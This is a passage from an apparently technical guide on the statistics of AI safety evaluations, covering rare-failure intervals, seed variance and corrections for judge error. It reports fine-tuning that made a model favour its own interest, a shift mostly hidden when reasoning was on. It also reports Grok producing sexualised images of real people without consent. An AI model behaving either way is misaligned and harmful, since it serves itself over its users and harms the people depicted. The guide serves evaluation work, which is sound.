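The self-interest test was most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on, because that model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and its results varied little. Llama gave the aligned answer about 63% of the time, and detecting a 5-point change would have taken about 140 questions instead of 30. The harmful-request test was the least sensitive and could easily miss a 10-point change, so finding "no significant change" would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

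### The same model with reasoning on and off

Whether Qwen reasoned before answering affected the results more than anything else in the study. The table shows the change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, compared with the model trained on correct advice under the same reasoning setting.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
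| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the model looked unchanged with reasoning on (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4) and 30 points worse with it off (−39.7 to −21.2). It also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Even reasoning limited to 256 tokens, about 200 words, was enough to hide most of the change at this level.

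More data with reasoning on would not have revealed this problem, because the test was already precise and its result was correct for that setting. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. A safety claim therefore has to specify the setting, and a developer should test every setting that users or operators can choose. A mitigation could also have the opposite weakness and work only when the model reasons first.

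The choice of metric mattered too. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, self-interest fell by about 18 points after fully harmful training, while the average over seven kinds of behaviour fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the main experiments, where self-interest fell by 12 points. A smaller drop was likely, because self-interest had been chosen for its large drop in the preliminary run.

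The study covers two small models and changes that Kaplan induced on purpose. The gap between settings could be larger or smaller in the most capable models.

### Variation between training runs

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the random seed used in training affects safety scores. The team trained two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Further runs on answers that one of the models had written brought the total to 150 copies, which the team tested with 440 unsafe requests.

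In the most extreme case, copies of Llama-3.2-1B that differed only in the seed complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Randomness in the answers contributed to that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Each rate has a standard error of at most 2 percentage points, so five tests of a single model would typically span less than 5 points. Training on either ordinary dataset made both models substantially more compliant, whatever the seed.

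A claim about a training method therefore needs another term in the variance. If true failure rates vary between runs with variance T, and the developer trains S models with the method and compares them with one fixed old version, the variance of the estimated change is roughly

T/S + (D + P/K)/N

Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 3 points, so that T = 0.0009, and the test has 400 prompts with five answers each. With a single training run, the minimum detectable change is about 9 points, compared with 3.1 points for a claim about that one model only. Unlimited prompts would lower the 9 points only to 8.4. Using five training runs with the original 400 prompts would lower it to about 5 points, or somewhat more after correcting for having only five clusters.

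Published checks of variation between seeds usually use only a few seeds. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, used three seeds each for its own method and a competing method, MAGIC. The main safety differences between the methods were 10 to 100 times as large as the spread between seeds. On compliance with harmless requests, the methods differed by 0.03 points, with standard deviations between seeds of 0.23 and 0.49, and *DACE* treats that difference as noise.

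Companion metrics can vary more across training seeds than harm metrics do. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained three versions of a refusal method with two seeds each. At matching stages of training, the rate of harmful answers differed between seeds by at most 2.3 points, but the rate of needless refusals differed by as much as 8.0 points. A developer with only one run could easily credit the method for a low rate of needless refusals that was due to the seed.

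The size of the problem also depends on the test. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, one question-answering test produced more significant differences than random sampling of questions would explain, and a sentence-completion test produced fewer. An interval that accounts only for the sampling of prompts can therefore be a poor guide to the results of another training run.

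Some developers lack the resources to retrain. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on another safety-training method, kept each trained model fixed and generated five new answers to each of 50 prompts. This measures answer variance for two of its seven models, but the paper acknowledges that it does not replace training with several seeds.

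## Small samples, rare failures and zero counts

The standard-error formulas used so far assume that chance errors roughly follow a normal distribution, which requires a reasonable number of failures. Suppose a model fails on 3 of 300 prompts before a mitigation and on none of another 300 afterwards. The usual 95% interval for the old failure rate is 1% ± 1.1 points, which includes impossible negative rates. For the new version, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 300 prompts without a failure are not enough to show that the model can never fail.

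### Why the normal interval fails

The formula √(p(1 − p)/n) requires the true rate, but a developer has only the observed one. A sample that happens to contain too few failures makes both the estimate and the standard error too small, so the interval is narrowest when it is most likely to miss the true rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bowyer et al. accept that the approximation works well with thousands of questions.

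The number of failures in a sample matters more than the number of answers, so even a thousand answers may be too few when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 answers contains no failures 37% of the time. In those cases the interval runs from 0% to 0% and misses the true rate, so intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations with at most 100 items and true rates from 2% to 98%. In the worst case, the normal interval contained the true rate only 17% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap did equally badly, because resampling a dataset that contains no failures can never produce a failure.

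### Intervals for a single rate

The *Wilson interval* contains every candidate rate θ for which the observed rate p̂ lies within z standard errors of θ, with the standard error calculated at θ instead of at p̂. Solving |p̂ − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n) for θ gives

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit L is the rate at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit U is the rate at which x or fewer would:

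- Σ from k = x to n of C(n,k) Lᵏ(1 − L)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025
- Σ from k = 0 to x of C(n,k) Uᵏ(1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When x is zero, L is zero too.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for the failure rate and updates it with the data. In the beta-binomial model, a Beta(a, b) prior and x failures in n answers give a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) distribution, and the middle 95% of that distribution gives an interval for the failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues use Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, which cannot be said of a 95% confidence interval.

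| Method | 3 failures in 300 | 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.13% to 2.13% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.34% to 2.90% | 0% to 1.26% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.21% to 2.89% | 0% to 1.22% |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 1) prior | 0.36% to 2.88% | 0.01% to 1.22% |

The choice of prior visibly affects the upper limit when there are no failures. Beta(½, ½), another common prior, would lower it from 1.22% to 0.83%, so a report should state which prior it used.

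In Arawjo's simulations, the Wilson interval contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst case. The figures for Clopper-Pearson were 97.6% and 95.0%. Wilson is a sensible default, and Clopper-Pearson suits safety claims that need guaranteed coverage, though its interval is slightly wider.

Both intervals assume independent answers. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) compared Wilson intervals with intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters, because repeated trials shared a prompt. The bootstrap intervals were wider by a median factor of 4.1 for individual models and by a factor of 7.6 for the pooled estimate.

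### Comparing two versions with few failures

For two separate samples, *Newcombe's interval* combines the Wilson limits. Let p₁ be the old rate with limits l₁ and u₁, and p₂ the new rate with limits l₂ and u₂. The interval for the fall, p₁ − p₂, runs

- from (p₁ − p₂) − √( (p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)² )
- to (p₁ − p₂) + √( (u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)² )

For the change from 3 in 300 to 0 in 300, it runs from a rise of 0.4 points to a fall of 2.9.

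*Fisher's exact test* gives the matching p-value. It takes the total of three failures among 600 answers as fixed and calculates how they would divide between the versions if the mitigation had no effect. The probability that all three come from the old version is

(300 × 299 × 298) / (600 × 599 × 598) = 0.124

The opposite split is equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.25. With samples of this size, a fall from five failures to none gives a p-value just above 0.05, and a fall from six to none gives one below it.

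The Bayesian model seems more favourable to the mitigation. With Beta(1, 1) priors for both versions, the probability that the new failure rate is lower is 94%. The two results measure different things, since these priors rule out the two rates being exactly equal. Bowyer and colleagues also cite a 1969 proof that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors. In this example, these priors amount to starting as if the new version had already failed once and the old one had given one safe answer. The probability that the mitigation did not help is then 12.4%, exactly half of Fisher's two-sided p-value.

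If both versions answered the same prompts, the *exact McNemar test* applies. With b fixed prompts and c new failures, the two-sided p-value is

2 × Σ from i = 0 to min(b, c) of C(b + c, i) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ

up to a maximum of 1. Three fixed prompts and no new failures again give 0.25. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, compared two ways for an AI agent to control a computer network. The agent failed in all six scenarios with one interface and succeeded in all six with the other, which gives 2/2⁶ = 0.031. A single scenario with the same result under both interfaces would have raised this to 0.0625.

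Exact tests tend to be conservative because the possible p-values come in large steps. Arawjo recommends the *mid-p* version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If a mitigation fixes three prompts and breaks none, the mid-p value is 0.125. If it fixes five and breaks none, the value is 0.031.

Arawjo and Bowyer and colleagues disagree about which interval to use for pairs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation between the two versions. Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval, a simple formula that adds one to both b and c:

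(b − c)/(n + 2) ± z√( [ (b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − ((b − c)/(n + 2))² ] / (n + 2) )

In Arawjo's simulations, its worst-case coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, whose coverage also deteriorated beyond about 125 items. The difference is modest, and the two agree that neither the normal interval nor the bootstrap is reliable in small samples. If a mitigation fixes three of 300 prompts, the Bonett-Price interval runs from a 0.5-point rise in the failure rate to a 2.4-point fall.

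### Reuters' tests of Grok

A small sample can leave a comparison unresolved even when failures are common. On January 14, 2026, the social media company X announced that its chatbot Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Nine Reuters reporters then submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts on January 14–16 (82%) and for 29 of 43 on January 27–28 (67%).

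The normal interval for this 14-point fall runs from −32 to +3 points. Newcombe's interval is almost the same, at −31 to +3, because neither rate is close to 0% or 100%. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.15.

These calculations treat the 98 prompts as independent, but they came from nine people, and at least one reporter followed a successful request with more extreme ones about the same photo. If each reporter contributed equally and results from the same reporter had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about −38 to +9, and accounting for having only nine clusters would widen it further. Comparing each reporter's two rounds could recover some precision, but the published totals are not broken down by reporter.

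Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* places both rounds of tests after X announced its restrictions, so neither round provides a baseline and the fall between them does not measure the restrictions' effect. The restrictions may not have been fully working during the first round, since The Washington Times (2026) noted on January 15 that multiple reports suggested Grok could still undress people. Reuters had also asked X and xAI, which makes Grok, for comment five days before the second round, which gave them an opportunity to change something. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model, changes in policy or randomness.

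The outcome measure was also ambiguous. Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but only seven of its replies described the request as inappropriate. In other cases it returned a generic error, did not respond, or showed a different person, so a temporary technical fault could look like a safety improvement.

The tests showed that Grok still often produced these images two weeks after the announcement, even after explicit warnings that the subjects did not consent. Even if all of a reporter's prompts gave the same result, leaving only nine independent observations, the Wilson interval for the second round would run from about 36% to 88%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts, so refusal was technically feasible. The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualised images in the large numbers seen earlier, so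 X's restrictions may have worked on that account, which these counts did not cover.

### What zero failures can establish

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is the *rule of three*. Zero failures in 300 answers give an upper bound of about 1%. The table's limits for zero failures are slightly higher because two-sided intervals leave only 2.5% in each tail.

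A test with no failures is stronger evidence of an improvement if failures were more common before. Kaur compares the probability of seeing no failures if the failure rate has halved with the probability if it is unchanged. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, seeing no failures is about 14 times as likely if the rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5% as if it is still 1%. If the old rate was 0.1%, halving it makes that result only 1.3 times as likely. An unchanged model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

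Clustering further weakens the evidence from a zero count. Suppose the 300 safe answers consist of five answers to each of 60 prompts. If answers to the same prompt always agree, there are only 60 independent observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 4.9%. For intermediate cases, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate, and warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact formula. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is 150, so the shortcut would give a bound of 3/150, or 2%, while the beta-binomial model gives about 1.5%.

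Data without any failures contain no information about how failures cluster, so the correlation has to come from elsewhere, such as the old version's results. The clustered model used by Bowyer and colleagues has a prior that favours strong correlation, with a median of about 0.6, so it would give a conservative bound when no failures are observed.

### How many answers a rare failure requires

With separate samples, the number of answers per version needed for 80% power is

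n = 2.8² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a halving of the failure rate, a developer needs about 430 answers per version if the old rate is 10%, 4,700 if it is 1%, and 47,000 if it is 0.1%. In each case, the old version should produce about 45 failures and the new one half as many. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect a halving from 1% only 23% of the time.

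Pairing can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose the mitigation fixes half the failing prompts and creates no new failures, and each prompt always gives the same result. An exact McNemar test then needs about 16,000 prompts to detect a drop in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. With that many, the mitigation would fix about eight prompts on average, and would fix the six or more needed for a significant result about 80% of the time. Random variation in answers and new failures would both increase the number of prompts needed. At such low failure rates, a judge's false alarms can also outnumber the real failures.

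### Sampling likely failures more heavily

The simplest form of the unequal sampling that OpenAI's replay researchers suggested is *stratified sampling*. A developer divides traffic into groups, or strata, and samples each at its own rate. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of traffic and has an observed failure rate p̂_h among n_h sampled answers, the overall rate and its variance are estimated by

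- rate = Σ W_h p̂_h
- variance = Σ W_h² p̂_h(1 − p̂_h)/n_h

Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in 9% of these and in 0.01% of the rest, so the overall failure rate is about 0.1%. The developer samples 2,000 flagged conversations and 8,000 unflagged ones.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Answers sampled | Expected failures | Contribution to overall rate |
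|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1% | 2,000 | 180 | 0.01 × 9% = 0.09% |
| Not flagged | 99% | 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.01% |

Dividing all the failures by all the answers would give 1.8%, 18 times too high. The weighted estimate gives the correct 0.1% and is as precise as a simple random sample of about 61,000 conversations. To minimize the variance, the developer makes each n_h proportional to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), using rough guesses for the rates p_h.

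The unflagged stratum still needs a large sample. One failure there adds about 0.012 percentage points to the estimate, 25 times as much as a failure in the flagged stratum. If the sample contains no unflagged failures, which is quite likely, the variance formula wrongly gives that stratum a variance of zero. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/8,000, which would add 0.037 percentage points to the overall rate.

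More generally, the developer can give each conversation its own selection probability, πᵢ, and weight each sampled result by 1/πᵢ. With yᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate over M conversations is

(1/M) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

If every conversation has a known, positive chance of selection, weighting each sampled conversation by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate. A conversation with a 1-in-100 chance, for example, gets a weight of 100. Weighting also lets the developer use the old version's failures without the selection bias described earlier. The developer can include all the prompts that failed and a random 1% of those that did not, run both versions afresh on all of them, and give the prompts that did not fail a weight of 100. Weighting cannot correct a test set made up only of old failures, because the other prompts had no chance of selection.

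### Success within repeated attempts

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Halving the per-attempt rate to 0.5% lowers that chance to 39%, a relative reduction of 38%.

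When prompts differ in success rate, the developer must apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results. Suppose 10% of harmful requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the rest never succeed. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. Applying the formula to that average gives 63% of requests succeeding within 100 attempts, when the correct figure is 10%. This method gives too high a figure whenever prompts differ in success rate and k is greater than 1.

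The error can also hide which mitigation is better. Both of these halve the average rate from 1% to 0.5%:

| Mitigation | Requests that can succeed | Success per attempt on those | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Halves the success rate on every vulnerable request | 10% | 5% | 9.9% |
| Fully protects half of the vulnerable requests | 5% | 10% | 5.0% |

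The first mitigation gives almost no protection against a persistent attacker, while the second protects half of the requests that were vulnerable.

The average failure rate is still the right input for estimating the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts, averaged the prompts' failure rates, and multiplied the result by the expected number of queries. If the test has the same mix of prompts as real use, an average rate of 1% implies 10,000 expected failures per million queries, no matter how unevenly the failures are spread across prompts.

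To estimate success within k attempts, a developer needs repeated answers to each prompt. If prompt i fails fᵢ times in m independent answers, and k is no larger than m, an unbiased estimate for that prompt is

1 − C(m − fᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

which is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one failure. With 100 answers, two failures and k = 10, the estimate is 19%. The developer can then use these estimates as the prompt scores in a paired comparison.

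Estimating the chance of at least one failure over more attempts than were tested requires a model of how failure rates vary between prompts. Zero failures in ten answers to one prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% per attempt, and at that rate 100 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure probabilities started near zero with few samples and stabilised only after a moderate number.

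## Correcting for mistakes by the judge

When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Suppose a judge flags 6% of answers as unsafe before a mitigation and 4% afterwards. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the judge misses some unsafe answers, so neither figure is the true failure rate.

Let q₁ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of truly unsafe answers it flags, and q₀ its *specificity*, the share of truly safe answers it passes. If the true failure rate is t, the flagged rate is

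p = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t)

The first term counts detected failures and the second counts false alarms. Solving for t gives

t = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the true rates in the example are 0.03/0.77 = 3.9% and 0.01/0.77 = 1.3%. Failures fell by 67%, although flags fell by only 33%.

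If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, then

p(new) − p(old) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × (t(new) − t(old))

The factor q₀ + q₁ − 1 is Youden's index, J. Here it is 0.77, so a true fall of 2.6 points appears as one of 2.0 points. Constant error rates shrink the absolute difference but preserve its direction, as long as the judge does better than chance. They distort the relative reduction more, because false alarms add about 3 points to both flagged rates.

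### When accuracy differs between versions

Suppose the new version refuses in plainer words, so the judge misclassifies fewer refusals as compliance and its specificity rises to 98%. The new failure rate is then 0.02/0.78 = 2.6%, so the true rate has fallen by only 34%. If specificity had risen to 99.1%, the same flagged rates would mean that the true failure rate had not fallen at all.

Sensitivity matters less in this example because there are few unsafe answers to miss. If specificity stayed at 97% and sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the true reduction would be 55% instead of 67%.

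The general formula separates the real change from the change in accuracy:

p(new) − p(old) = J(old) × (t(new) − t(old)) + Δq₁ × t(new) − Δq₀ × (1 − t(new))

Here Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity. The one-point rise in specificity reduces false alarms, which accounts for about half of the two-point fall in flags.

Differences in accuracy can be much larger than this. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) compared three language models' verdicts on code patches with the results of automated tests. The patches were written by 35 AI agents for 250 software issues. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, missed between 7.5% and 95% of the failed patches, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to miss a larger share of the failures by agents that solved more issues, even among failures on the same issue. If unsafe answers behave similarly, a more capable new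 version could look safer simply because its failures are harder to recognise.

Jiapeng Li also compared 20 pairs of successive versions. The judges' uncorrected estimates of the change were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting each new version's score with error rates measured on its predecessor raised the average error to 19.5 points. Part of the difference in flagged rates comes from a change in the judge's accuracy. The correction divides that part by J along with the rest, which makes the error larger when the judge is weak.

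A shared correction can even produce a confidence interval that lies entirely on the wrong side of zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction based only on Qwen's answers put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction still showed a clear gap when the true gap was 0.3 points.

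A developer therefore has to check the judge on answers from both versions. Showing that the judge is equally accurate on both takes many human labels. For example, detecting a rise in specificity from 97% to 98% with 80% power would require labels for about 3,800 safe answers from each version.

### Prediction-powered inference for a change

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the difference directly, without assuming that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. For a paired comparison, it has four steps:

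1. Have the judge score both versions' answers to N prompts, and calculate its average difference between the versions.
2. Draw another m prompts at random from the same source, and have both the judge and human raters score both versions' answers to them.
3. On those m prompts, subtract the human difference from the judge's difference. The average result is the judge's average error in the change.
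4. Subtract that error from the average in step 1.

Let zᵢ be the judge's difference on prompt i and dᵢ the human difference. The estimate and its variance are

- change = mean of z over N prompts − mean of (z − d) over m prompts
- variance = Var(z)/N + Var(z − d)/m

If the new style causes the judge to raise fewer false alarms, the same happens on the labelled prompts, so the subtraction removes the effect on average. The correction needs human labels for both versions, because an error that affects only one version cannot be detected from labels for the other.

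A noisy judge can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. The tuned version, *PPI++*, avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

change = mean of d over m prompts + λ × (mean of z over N prompts − mean of z over m prompts)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. With the best weight, the variance is

(Var(d)/m) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + m)]

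where ρ is the correlation between the judge's differences and the human ones. A useless judge gets a weight near zero and does no harm in a large sample.

### Comparing the two corrections

The Rogan-Gladen correction has a different variance. For a single version, with n judged answers and a separate set of m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe answers labelled by humans, Lee and colleagues give

Var(t) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

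When failures are rare, uncertainty about the judge's specificity is usually the largest source of uncertainty in the corrected failure rate. For the old version in the example, the best split of a fixed labelling budget is about ten safe answers for each unsafe one.

If both versions share one estimate of the judge's accuracy, much of this uncertainty cancels. Fiedler gives the variance of the corrected change as

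Var(z)/(N J²) + (p(new) − p(old))² × [ q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J⁴

The table applies these formulas to the example with 5,000 judged prompts and another 500 with human labels for both versions. It assumes that the mitigation fixes 3.1% of prompts and breaks 0.5%, that the judge is equally accurate on both versions, and that its errors on the two answers to a prompt are unrelated.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval for the 2.6-point fall |
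|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, one accuracy estimate for both versions | 0.60 points | 1.4 to 3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate estimate for each version | 1.58 points | −0.5 to 5.7 |
| Human labels alone | 0.84 points | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| PPI | 1.23 points | 0.2 to 5.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.74 points | 1.1 to 4.1 |

The first method is the most precise only because it assumes the judge is equally accurate before and after the mitigation. If the judge's specificity had risen to 98%, the true fall would have been 1.3 points, just outside that method's interval.

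*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a single rate, ordinary PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. The proof assumes that humans label a random sample of the answers under study. In tests on human preferences between chatbots, with a tenth of the data labeled, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen.

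The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the labelled answers are not a random sample, as may happen when a developer uses an older labelled set with many more failures than the current test. Lee and colleagues show that their estimator remains valid after such a shift if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, whereas PPI can become biased. If the developer deliberately labelled more of the flagged answers and knows each answer's chance of selection, the inverse weights described in the previous section also make the PPI estimate valid.

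For most before-and-after comparisons, PPI++ with fresh labels from both versions is the better choice. The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when new labels are unavailable and there is good evidence that the judge's accuracy has not changed. Without that evidence, the developer can calculate the change for a range of plausible accuracies, as in the example with specificities of 97%, 98% and 99.1%.

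Neither correction can make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to estimate a single failure rate when human labels are scarce. The method restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range, which can introduce some bias but lowers variance. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to 30% when the method also let accuracy vary with the judge's confidence.

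### Why a judge saves fewer labels in a paired comparison

A judge that estimates one version's failure rate well may add little to a paired comparison. When the judge labels many prompts, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between the differences the judge finds between versions and the differences humans find. This can be low even when the judge labels each version accurately, because most prompts give the same result under both.

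On AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels, Jiapeng Li found that the judges' scores multiplied the effective number of labels by an average of 1.64 for one agent's success rate, but by only 1.30 for the difference between two agents. On the software issues, adding the judges' scores to 80 tasks with known results narrowed the interval for a change by just 5%. Developers should therefore plan to have humans label almost as many tasks as they would without a judge.

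The gain is larger when the judge makes the same mistake on both versions' answers to a prompt, because that mistake cancels in zᵢ. Using the same judge, with the same instructions, for both answers makes this more likely.

### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

A developer may want to show that the new version's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this purpose that allows for an imperfect judge. If the limit on the true rate is τ, the matching limit on the flagged rate is

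τ′ = (1 − q₀) + Jτ

The version passes only if its flagged rate is lower than

τ′ − 1.645 × √( τ′(1 − τ′)/n + τ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − τ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ )

The last two terms under the root allow for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In large samples, a version whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass about 5% of the time.

With a limit of 5% and the judge from the example, τ′ is 6.85%. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 answers and humans label another 500, of which about 20 are unsafe. The cut-off for the flagged rate is then about 5.4%. A version with a flagged rate of 4% passes, but one with a flagged rate of 6% fails even though its true failure rate, 3.9%, is below the limit.

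Feng and colleagues use the term "Oracle Gap" for the power lost when the judge's accuracy has to be estimated. In this example, a version with a true rate of 3.9% would pass about 97% of the time if the judge's accuracy were known exactly, but only about 24% of the time if it were estimated from 500 labels. Judging more answers would barely raise the 24%.

A test that used only the 500 human labels would pass the same version about 28% of the time, so here the judge adds nothing. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test has more power than human labels alone:

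J² > [ τ² q₁(1 − q₁)/t + (1 − τ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/(1 − t) ] / [ t(1 − t) ]

In the example, the left side is 0.59 and the right side is 1.00, so the condition fails. If the judge had 99% specificity, the left side would be 0.62 and the right side 0.52, and the condition would hold.

In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, tests based on PPI usually had more power than this one, though less than a test with known judge accuracy. The advantage of their test is that it shows whether the obstacle is poor sensitivity, poor specificity or too few labels. It relies on normal approximations, which can fail for rare events. It also requires the developer to choose the judge on separate data, because picking whichever judge gives a pass on the calibration set would make false passes more common.

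### Judge errors that cancel and those that remain

Messing measured how much the choice of judge affects safety ratings. Four models answered demonstration prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and three language models judged each of the 141 answers several times under different wordings of the instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreement about particular answers contributed another 16.7%, and the judges' different reactions to the wording contributed 12.4%.

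In this analysis and in one of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the standard error of the safety score by 49%, but would cost nine times as much.

These figures are for a score meant to hold for judges beyond the one used. They do not apply directly to a change in score between versions, because some judge errors cancel when the same judge scores both.

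| Judge error | Effect on the measured change |
|---|---|
| False alarms at the same rate for both versions | Almost cancel in the difference when failures are rare, but understate the relative reduction |
| The same share of failures missed in both versions | Shrinks the difference |
| The same mistake on both versions' answers to a prompt | Cancels |
| Random inconsistency in the judge's labels | Adds noise, which more prompts reduce |
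| A different reaction to the new version's style | Biases the change, however many prompts there are |
| A new judge or new instructions after the mitigation | Biases the change unless one judge scores both sets of answers |

The 43.8% for overall strictness would therefore mostly cancel out in a paired difference. The 16.7% for particular answers would only partly cancel out, because the two versions give different answers to the same prompt. Messing's model does not include the interaction between the tested model and the judge, which is the main threat to a before-and-after comparison.

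To look for that interaction, a developer can calculate the change separately for each of several judges. If the metric falls four points under one judge and not at all under another, the result depends on the judge, and an interval from either judge alone would be too narrow. Agreement is less informative, because judges can share a bias. On AgentRewardBench, Jiapeng Li found that all 15 automatic evaluators missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. The difference was 5 points on average, and averaging the evaluators would not have removed it.

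### When the judge or the policy changes

Developers often replace a judge, edit its instructions or redefine what counts as unsafe while they are also changing the product. Comparing the old judge's scores for old answers with the new judge's scores for new ones then mixes the two changes. The remedy is to score the answers from both periods again:

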